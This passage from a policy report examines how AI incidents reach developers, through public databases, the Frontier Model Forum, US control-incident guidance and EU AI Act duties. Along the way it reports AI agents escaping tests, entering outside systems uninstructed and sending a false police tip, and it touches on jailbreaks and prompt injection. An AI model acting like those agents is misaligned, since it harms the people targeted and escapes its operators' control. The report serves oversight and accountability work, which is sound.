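That kind of search depends on which incidents the press covers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) warns that the AIID is not a representative sample. Journalists favour surprising or controversial stories, people submit only a very small fraction of those to the database, and nearly all the submissions are in English. AIAAIC is similarly skewed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that the United States accounts for 46.9% of AIAAIC incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%.

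The same study lists the AIID's most frequent deployers. Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise together account for roughly a quarter of the incidents. All six develop AI themselves, so they could often have learned of the problem from their own staff rather than from another company. Another 4% of incidents have an "unknown" deployer. The press is likely to miss failures at lesser-known companies that use someone else's model, such as an ordinary pharmacy chain.

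Published accounts also tend to appear late. For 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A few very late articles could explain much of that average, and the delay may be different for chatbots. But even a delay one-fifth as long would outlast logs that a developer keeps for 30 days. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims, adds that reports can take days, weeks or months to appear in databases, which is too slow for an emergency.

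The most serious gap for developers is information about what caused an incident. Using its method for classifying technical causes from public information, the AIID attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the training data. That label gives an engineer very little to work on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that better information might have identified a more specific cause, such as bad instructions to the people who rated the model's answers during training, which an engineer could rewrite.

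The AIID hosts several classification systems, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. Having several is defensible, since one sorts incidents by cause and another by harm. But Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a complete search by category is impossible.

A single database entry can represent one case or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual deaths, and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and these raised the estimated number of cases in 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases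 rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither increase shows that chatbots became more dangerous, because use and press attention also changed.

Another three of the 12 entries described safety tests rather than harm to real users. Under the current guide, editors normally exclude failures that occurred only in testing from the incident records, so a developer comparing years would also have to check whether editors had applied the same rules in every year.

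### MITRE's confidential exchange

Companies might supply better information if they did not have to publish it. In October 2024, the non-profit MITRE launched an AI incident-sharing scheme as part of its ATLAS catalogue. MITRE accepts submissions from anyone and considers the submitter's organisation for membership. Members receive protected, anonymised accounts of other organisations' incidents, whereas the public databases offer nothing in return for a submission.

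MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) describes incident records that cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. The records use an existing machine-readable format for security threats, so members can load them into tools they already have. IT Brew (2024) reports that MITRE removes identifying details and requires few fields because companies worry about their reputations.

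Anonymizing an incident report makes it less useful to the developer. If MITRE removes the deployer's name but leaves the model's, the developer can start testing but cannot ask the deployer for logs. If MITRE also removes the model's name, the developer cannot tell from the report that its model was involved, as with the bankruptcy motion. But naming the model might reveal the deployer when only a few companies use it in a particular way.

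There is little evidence of how well the exchange works. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new attack techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 new case studies and a first rapid-response report, but they give no figure for incidents shared in confidence. They thank 16 contributors to the wider project, including JPMorganChase, HCA Healthcare, Lloyds Banking Group and Microsoft. Many of the 16 are probably deployers, which is encouraging, but the list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

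The pharmacy would also struggle to fit its case into a scheme designed around attackers. McGregor, who directs the Responsible AI Collaborative, suggests that companies cooperate much less on accidents than on security because a record of accidents can be evidence in a product liability claim, even though both kinds of information help them make better products.

### The OECD's common questions

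In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a benchmark across countries and industries. Sidhu and colleagues note that it puts more weight on how people were using a system than the European Commission's template does. The OECD framework covers the system's autonomy, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI caused the harm directly or only contributed to it. It also lets the person filing the report describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system separately.

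That separation would suit the pharmacy. It could say that it had instructed the assistant to be reassuring, that the model had called a dangerous combination safe, and that it did not know which mattered more. A newspaper is unlikely to print that much detail, and the pharmacy may want to share it only with the developer.

The framework supplies questions but no place to submit the answers. The OECD is developing an open submission process for AIM based on it. This could bring in incidents that never made the news, but the published plan does not provide for passing submissions to the developer. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies will comply superficially, if at all, unless reporting is in their interest.

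### Whether public databases should alert companies

The public databases exist mainly for research and accountability, so it is somewhat unfair to criticise them for failing to notify developers. Atherton and McGregor present the AIID as a selective archive of public claims and responses, and caution researchers against treating it as a census of harm. The AIID's independence is a strength for accountability, because a developer and a deployer that would both prefer to keep an incident quiet cannot stop an editor from recording a court filing.

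Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the AIID, says the database can help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes. It cites aviation's incident records and the CVE system as inspirations. The AIID copied CVE's idea of a shared number for each case. In security work, the software's maker is also usually told privately before publication, but the AIID has no such step and could hardly add one, since its material is already public.

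Companies can follow new incidents by subscribing to notifications from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which are open to anyone with an account. The EU's code of practice expects developers of the most capable models to watch such databases. The AIID could also email each developer and deployer it identifies. At its recent pace of a few dozen new incidents a month, this would take little work, and it might reach a small chatbot company with nobody monitoring the news. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) would need to record companies' names before it could do the same.

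Such emails would still be about incidents that had already become public, so a mistake that the pharmacist catches at the counter would seldom prompt one.

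## Voluntary commitments and guidance on sharing incidents

Companies can also privately share what they know about failures before the failures reach the news. The leading developers have promised to do this several times since 2023, and US agencies have published guidance on whom to tell when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. The commitments and guidance are all voluntary, and most of them concern what developers tell governments or each other.

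### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to share information among themselves and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for this purpose. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties. Nine more companies signed over the following year. Some of them, such as Salesforce, sell products that run on other companies' models, but none of the eight commitments covered incident notification between a developer and its customers.

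Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by February 2025 explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Information sharing appears only in a list of good practices, as something to "work toward". The companies also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, but the commitments again gave deployers no specific role.

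Companies complied unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the sixteen White House signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights from theft. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025, the month after the Seoul deadline.

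Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but they can hardly check a promise to "work toward" sharing, because it has no deadline and no named recipient. If the sharing happens in private, a score based on public documents won't reflect it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members signed an agreement on what they would share 20 months later, in March 2025. Six of them took part in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because these companies compete, the Forum first had to build legal and technical arrangements that protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

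The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers are, how they work and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples are help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act on its own.

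The agreement also restricts how members use the information. A member may use it to detect threats, train models more safely, test them, strengthen safeguards, improve monitoring, find vulnerabilities in its own systems, prepare incident response plans, write internal safety policies and do safety research. For example, if Anthropic sent OpenAI a new jailbreak, OpenAI could generate similar examples and train its model to resist them, add the jailbreak to its tests, and search its traffic for attempts to use it, but could not use the jailbreak to persuade Anthropic's customers to switch.

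The agreement's nine permitted uses do not include warning customers. This matters most to deployers that have retrained an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair their copies. The member that received the jailbreak could presumably ask the sender for permission to warn these deployers, but the agreement does not make this a routine step.

After a year, the Forum called the results "promising". It credits the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at member firms and with helping to develop practical resources against misuse. Its account gives no examples and no figures for how many items members shared or how quickly anyone acted on them. The claim is plausible, since a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to test its own model with it, but outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

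### Members that are also hosts and deployers

Ordinary deployers do not belong to the Forum. The pharmacy chain could not join, and neither could the company that sold it the assistant, unless that company also developed frontier models. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud hosts as well as developers, and some members deploy each other's models. Microsoft, for example, built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models.

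The cloud hosts' membership could be quite useful. Amazon, for example, holds the Claude Fable traffic on Bedrock, which Anthropic never receives. If Amazon's reviewers found a jailbreak there, the agreement would give them an established way to report it to Anthropic, though Amazon's contracts with its customers might limit the detail. The agreement also lets members use shared information to improve systems that detect misuse, so Amazon could plausibly update Bedrock's filters to catch a jailbreak that Anthropic had reported. This would give the pharmacy some protection without its being told about the jailbreak.

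Many of the failures deployers see would still fall outside the agreement. The Forum deliberately limited it to the most serious risks distinctive to frontier AI. The wording on flaws covers weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety or its "intended functionality", which could describe an assistant that gives dangerous advice about warfarin, but the examples of flaws all involve attacks. The visitor asking about undetectable sedatives is not a "threat" in the agreement's sense either, unless they manipulate the model to get an answer.

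The Forum has good reasons for keeping the exchange narrow. It wants to bring together the teams who can fix these problems, and it warns that information without context or clear relevance becomes noise. Companies also share less if they fear that a regulator, competitor or plaintiff will use the information against them. A small group is also less likely to leak jailbreaks that work. The PHP leak showed how easily an embargo fails when many companies know the secret.

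These are reasons not to send every deployer a list of live jailbreaks, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse information from deployers, who could report a problem without seeing anyone else's. The Forum warns that useful information can be lost "because no one has been clearly designated to receive or act on" it, which could easily happen to the pharmacy's message about warfarin.

The Forum plans to include other frontier AI companies, explore sharing with governments, and distribute more safety tools across the industry. The tools might help deployers, but adding more developers would not let deployers take part in the sharing.

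### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the month after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence added to the earlier commitments, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. NIST is the US standards agency, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also defends government networks. Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that "super intelligence", or SI, is the government's preferred term for AI. The practices therefore also apply to agents well short of superhuman ability.

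The guidance followed a series of incidents that summer in which agents broke out of tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its central term is "control incident", which means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break rules or security measures its operator set. The rules can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

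NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its data, while in a control incident, the AI system causes the problem. An event can be both, such as when an agent hacks another company on its own initiative. But an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, such as by operating machinery, contacting outsiders or spending money without permission.

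The word "uninstructed" excludes many cases. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies regard its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The table applies this definition and the Forum's categories to some of the cases already discussed and to an insurer whose agent files claims.

| Event | Could Forum members share it under their agreement? | Is it a control incident? |
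|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's assistant says that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together | Doubtful | Only if the assistant counts as an agent and broke the pharmacy's rules |
| A visitor asks the assistant about sedatives that go unnoticed in a drink | Only if the visitor used a jailbreak | No, because the visitor asked for the answers |
| Attackers talk Meta's support assistant into resetting passwords | Probably, as an exploitable flaw | No, because the attackers directed it |
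| An insurer's agent submits a claim without the required approval | Probably not, unless it suggests a much larger danger | Yes, if the action is significant |
| The same jailbreak works on several developers' models | Yes | No |

Whether the warfarin case counts as a control incident depends on the pharmacy's instructions. If the pharmacy told the assistant to pass every medical question to a pharmacist, the assistant broke a rule, and this was arguably a control incident. Without that instruction, the assistant did its job badly but broke no rule. The customer is in hospital either way, so a deployer would be unwise to use this definition as its only test for whether to tell the developer.

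The guidance also leaves some doubt about whose wishes matter, because it refers to rules set by the agent's "operator", a term its three definitions do not cover. In announcing the practices, NSA (2026) instead describes significant actions outside the "user's intent". If an employee of the insurer tells the agent to file a claim as fast as possible and the agent skips the approval step, it may have done what the employee wanted, but it has broken the company's rule. That looks like a control incident under the guidance but perhaps not under the NSA's description.

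### Whom the practices cover

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) highlights models that are not yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards. According to the guidance, the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. NSA strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

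A deployer that followed this advice would give each agent access only to what its task requires, set criteria for scoring the severity of incidents and near misses, rehearse its response, and build a way to shut the agent down quickly. The monitoring and evidence practices would also help the deployer write a useful notice. For example, an insurer that had kept its agent's records could tell the developer exactly which approval the agent skipped and what it did next.

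Under Practice 2.3, the one most relevant to incoming notices, organisations should "create inbound reporting channels to receive reports of SI control incidents" and receive information from affected third parties. The practice does not specify who should send the incident reports, so an insurer whose AI agent had skipped an approval could reasonably use the developer's channel even if nobody had suffered a loss. Such a channel would be broader than many developers' security forms, which accept only reports of vulnerabilities.

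An inbound channel works only if people know which company to contact. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used OpenAI's channel, because it did not know whose agents had broken in. A deployer usually knows which company supplied its model, but it may not if it bought its product through two intermediaries.

Developers also have to notice incidents before they can tell customers or anyone else. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that the companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test because there is so much data. The agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend independent external auditors.

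### The meaning of "affected parties"

The last three practices concern whom to tell, under the headings "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". None of these headings mentions companies that build on the same model, so whether they should be told depends largely on whether they count as affected parties.

In defining a control incident, NIST, NSA and CISA write that an agent's uninstructed actions "may or may not affect an external party". They add that an incident's severity depends partly on its impact on internal or external systems. The most natural reading is that a party is affected if the agent did something to it or its systems. That includes Services Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered, and the Philadelphia police, who received the false murder tip. It does not obviously include an insurer that runs its claims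 agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the tip, because the agent in that incident did nothing to the insurer or its systems.

The insurer could reply that it is affected, since its own agent might behave the same way. But if every company that uses a popular model is an affected party whenever that model misbehaves, the developer would have to coordinate with an enormous number of companies after every incident. "Coordinate" suggests a two-way discussion, perhaps about timing or evidence, which is reasonable to have with a police department but impractical with every customer.

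The insurer needs a short one-way message, which it would probably have to get from the public account recommended in practice 10. Such an account can work well for deployers if it names the model and version, describes what the agent was doing, and appears promptly. It cannot safely include details that would help an attacker repeat the incident, but a private notice to customers could include some of them. A report to the government under practice 9 would help the insurer only if the agency passed on a warning.

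Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, contends that the guidance also leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Its voluntary status is a weakness for them, since a victim cannot require a developer to coordinate. Still, a recommendation to contact affected parties gives a victim or a journalist a standard to cite when a developer has kept quiet for two months.

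### Responsibilities that NIST has yet to settle

On 14 May 2026, before most of that summer's escapes became public, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere to discuss how to manage AI incidents in general. It published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621.

The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to the announcement of NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). This is a much wider scope than that of the October practices. The sedative questions would count as possible misuse and the warfarin answer as a malfunction, so both would be covered whether or not an agent broke its operator's rules.

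The report also examines the roles of the organisations that have to manage an incident. NIST lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" among the areas for future work, which is a fairly clear sign that these responsibilities remain unsettled. The developer is clearly responsible for repairing a broken model on its own servers, but it is much less clear who should investigate when the model, the deployer's instructions and a cloud host's filter may each have contributed, or who should tell the customer in hospital.

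NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. The update may help deployers more than another document about frontier models would, because a hospital's security team, for example, is more likely to consult guidance it already uses. A few lines in the guide about when to contact a model's developer could reach thousands of organisations that have never heard of the Forum.

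### Proposals for a sharing centre

Other industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Members report attacks and weaknesses, and the centre's staff compare the reports, remove identifying details where necessary and circulate what others need to know. American financial companies have had an ISAC since 1999. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for an AI version, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors.

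This proposal would include more deployers than the Forum does, because hospitals and banks count as critical infrastructure. A toy company such as FoloToy would probably not qualify. The proposal's focus on security threats would also leave out the warfarin mistake.

More than a year later, people working on AI security still thought sharing needed work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to identify and rank priorities. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The proposal is for trusted systems that connect AI developers, the rest of industry and government. NIST also still listed incident information sharing as future work in November 2026.

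The ranking comes from a small group of twenty-odd experts and covers only security problems. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests in which Gemini entered three companies' systems. They disclose that Irregular could profit from the recommendations on testing and auditing, and RAND, a research organisation that co-produced the paper, had independent reviewers check it for bias. But Irregular has less obvious reason to exaggerate the value of a sharing centre.

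Whether AI needs its own centre is debatable. Banks and hospitals already have sector centres with staff they trust, and CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) invites both developers and adopters of AI to share security information with CISA. Adding AI incidents to these channels would be quicker than creating an institution. But the same model may run a bank's chat window, a hospital's note-taking tool and a pharmacy's assistant. Three sector centres could each receive one puzzling report, and no one would see the pattern unless the centres shared their reports with each other or all sent them to the developer.

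A new centre would also have to decide how widely recipients may share its warnings. Security organisations commonly mark such limits with the labels of the Traffic Light Protocol. The October practices are labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share them. Under TLP:AMBER, recipients may share a warning with people who need to know in their own organisation and its clients, so a developer could warn the companies that use its model. Under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, recipients may share it only within their own organisation, so deployers that do not belong to the centre would not receive it.

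Gekker and colleagues rank incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, ahead of the sharing systems. They want the playbooks to account for AI supply chains and the different ways companies deploy models. Companies could start writing playbooks without waiting for a centre. The pharmacy's might be a single page listing contacts at the chatbot company, the cloud host and the developer, and the logs to save before anyone deletes them.

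## Duties to notify in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some incidents. A company that uses certain high-stakes AI products will have to tell the product's maker about a serious incident, and the maker will have to tell the authorities. Most of these duties have not taken effect yet, and the Act does not expressly require a developer to warn the companies that build on its model.

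The Act uses the word "provider" for two kinds of company. A model provider trains a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. A system provider sells a finished product under its own name, often built on another company's model. If the pharmacy bought its assistant from a chatbot company, the chatbot company is the system provider and the pharmacy is the deployer.

### Documents and contracts

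Even before an incident, Article 53 requires a model provider to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their products. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the maximum input size and the origin of the training data. The list does not include incidents or known faults.

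System providers can also ask developers for more information. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to answer system providers' requests for necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A recruitment-software company could therefore ask whether a model had ever treated women's CVs differently from men's, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

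Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider must investigate serious incidents, so the agreement ought to cover the model developer's help with an investigation. A careful lawyer would also ask for prompt warning of known faults. But the Act leaves the wording to the two companies and sets no time limit for such warnings, and a start-up that buys access on a large developer's standard terms has little power to change those terms.

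If the system provider rents the model from a cloud host, its agreement may be with the host rather than the developer. The host's promise to help investigate is then of little use unless the developer has made the host a similar promise.

These rules are hard to apply to open-weight models. The Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from the documentation duty, unless the model is among the most capable. It also exempts most suppliers of open-source components from the requirement for a written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could reach an agreement with a company that has downloaded its model without the developer's knowledge. In practice the licence may be the only agreement, and the licences of many popular models contain no clause about incidents.

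### The definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
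- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four categories in the definition require something to have happened, so near misses are excluded. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets parts of the definition quite broadly. It counts any condition that puts someone in hospital as serious harm to health. It also treats an indirect cause as enough, for example when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it.

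The draft would make an infringement of fundamental rights reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale", a condition that does not appear in the Act. The European Commission wants to spare authorities from receiving many reports that need no action. That is sensible for the authorities, but the same definition also determines when a deployer has to tell the system provider about a serious incident, and the provider may well want to hear about small cases.

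The customer on warfarin ended up in hospital, so her case would pass the health test. But the Act would not require the pharmacy to tell anyone, because its duties for deployers and system providers cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries and refunds is in neither group, even if it sometimes gives medical advice that it shouldn't.

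### From the deployer to the authorities

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the system provider. It must then inform any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules for such products. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the system provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties.

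Article 26(5) also sets a lower threshold for notification, which could cover some near misses. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. A hospital that depends on the system may be slow to conclude that such a risk exists, because the hospital would then have to stop using it.

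*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the system provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it occurred, as soon as the provider has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete if the provider completes it later.

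The system provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule does not obviously bind the developer of the underlying model, which could replace or retire the version involved without knowing about the investigation.

If the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think that the system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A hospital could therefore learn about a fault that another hospital had discovered.

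System providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws will need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. The draft guidance gives credit scoring as an example. A bank might report a failed computer system under financial law, and report under the AI Act only that its model had rejected applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

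### Reports by developers of the most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

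Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this. Signatories have to look for incidents in media reports, research papers, incident databases and other sources. They must also give users, companies that build on the model and other outsiders a way to report incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities. The Code does not prescribe a form for this channel, so a monitored email address might be enough.

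The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Type of harm | System provider, under Article 73 | Model provider, under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

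A report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, and what the signatory has done in response. The signatory must also analyse the root cause. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps the records for at least five years.

The Code's deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved, so they never start for a developer that does not hear about the warfarin case. The Act does not oblige the pharmacy to tell the developer. If the pharmacy did so through the developer's channel, and the model was one of the most capable, the developer would probably have to tell the AI Office within 15 days.

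Deployers could also usefully tell developers about near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code mentions near misses several times, although the Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But developers may not hear about near misses, because deployers have no duty to report them to developers.

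Outsiders cannot easily see how well companies follow Commitment 9. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared company practices and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans for AI safety incidents. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, but Article 55 applies to companies whether they sign or not.

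### After the Digital Omnibus

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by adopting the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

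Articles 20, 25, 26 and 27 are all in the postponed part of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for Article 27, which covers assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights. It is less clear whether Article 73 was postponed. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Under that wording, Article 73 was not postponed, and an online edition of the Act still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.

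Whether Article 73 already applies probably makes no practical difference before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed. An authority would therefore struggle to penalise a company for not reporting an incident in 2026. Even if Article 73 already applied, system providers would have to report incidents that their customers were not yet obliged to tell them about.

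| Duty | Who informs whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Model provider gives documentation to system providers | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Provider of a most capable model reports to the AI Office | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25(4) | Supplier and system provider agree on information and help | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer informs the system provider, then the authority | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
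| Article 20 | System provider informs deployers | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 73 | System provider reports to the authority | Formally perhaps since 2 August 2026; in practice with the other high-risk duties |

The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that an employer bought in 2026 might therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing the tool's underlying model could well count as a significant change, but the software company and its customers may disagree about whether it does.

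The draft guidance doesn't seem to be final either. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives a publication date of 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline, and invites comments until 7 November 2025. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. The draft also has gaps. For example, it lists two situations in which a deployer may treat the provider as unreachable, but the second is just an ellipsis in brackets. A company planning for 2027 can use the 24-hour limit as a working assumption, but the limit is not yet settled.

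### A hiring tool that rejects applicants unlawfully

This example is set in 2028, when the duties for hiring systems should apply. A supermarket chain in Spain uses a tool that reads CVs and decides which applicants a manager will see. A recruitment-software company sells the tool, which runs on a developer's general-purpose model. On Monday 6 March, the chain's staff discover that the tool has rejected hundreds of people with North African names who were as well qualified as people it accepted.

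The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, and EU law prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds of ethnic origin. The draft guidance gives a nearly identical case as an example of a serious incident. The software company could not defend itself by pointing out that a human manager made the final choice, because the manager saw only the applicants who had passed the tool's check.

| By when | Who tells whom | Source of the duty |
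|---|---|---|
| 7 March | The supermarket tells the software company, then any importer or distributor and the Spanish authority | Article 26(5), with the draft's 24-hour limit |
| 21 or 22 March | The software company reports to the Spanish authority | Article 73 |
| Immediately after hearing | The Spanish authority tells the Commission | Article 73 |
| No deadline | The software company tells the developer | None, unless their contract requires it |
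| 15 days after learning of its model's role | The developer tells the AI Office | Article 55 and the Code, if the model is among the most capable |
| No deadline | The developer tells other companies that build hiring tools on the model | None |

The software company's deadline has two possible dates because Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The deadline is 21 March if the supermarket's knowledge counts, and 22 March if only the software company's does and it hears a day later. The difference would matter more if the supermarket spent ten days consulting its lawyers before telling the software company, which might then have only five days left if the supermarket's knowledge counts. The draft guidance mentions only the provider's awareness in its account of the 15-day limit, which supports the later date.

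If the same tool had also rejected people in France and Italy, the rejections could be a widespread infringement. The software company would then have to report within two days, before it could find out much about the cause.

The software company can run the rejected CVs again with the names changed, but, like the pharmacy, it would probably need the developer's help to find the cause. It therefore has a strong practical reason to contact the developer, and a contract written under Article 25(4) should entitle it to an answer. But if the company finds it can solve the problem by changing its own instructions, it may never contact the developer.

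If the supermarket controls the tool's logs, it must keep them for at least six months, so the evidence of the tool's decisions should still exist. The developer may have deleted its copy of the traffic, if it had one, after 30 days.

Under Article 20, the software company should inform other employers that use the same tool of the fault. But a rival software company whose tool runs on the same model may hear nothing, even if its tool is rejecting the same people. The Spanish authority, the Commission and perhaps the developer would know about the problem by then, but the Act does not clearly require any of them to tell the rival.

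In a smaller case, a restaurant that finds the tool has wrongly rejected three people could decide that this is not "large scale", so it has no serious incident to notify. Fifty restaurants could each reach the same conclusion. The rule on risks should cover these cases, because a biased tool endangers applicants' rights however few have applied, but a restaurant's owner would need to know the rule exists to follow it.

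### Whether a developer must warn its deployers

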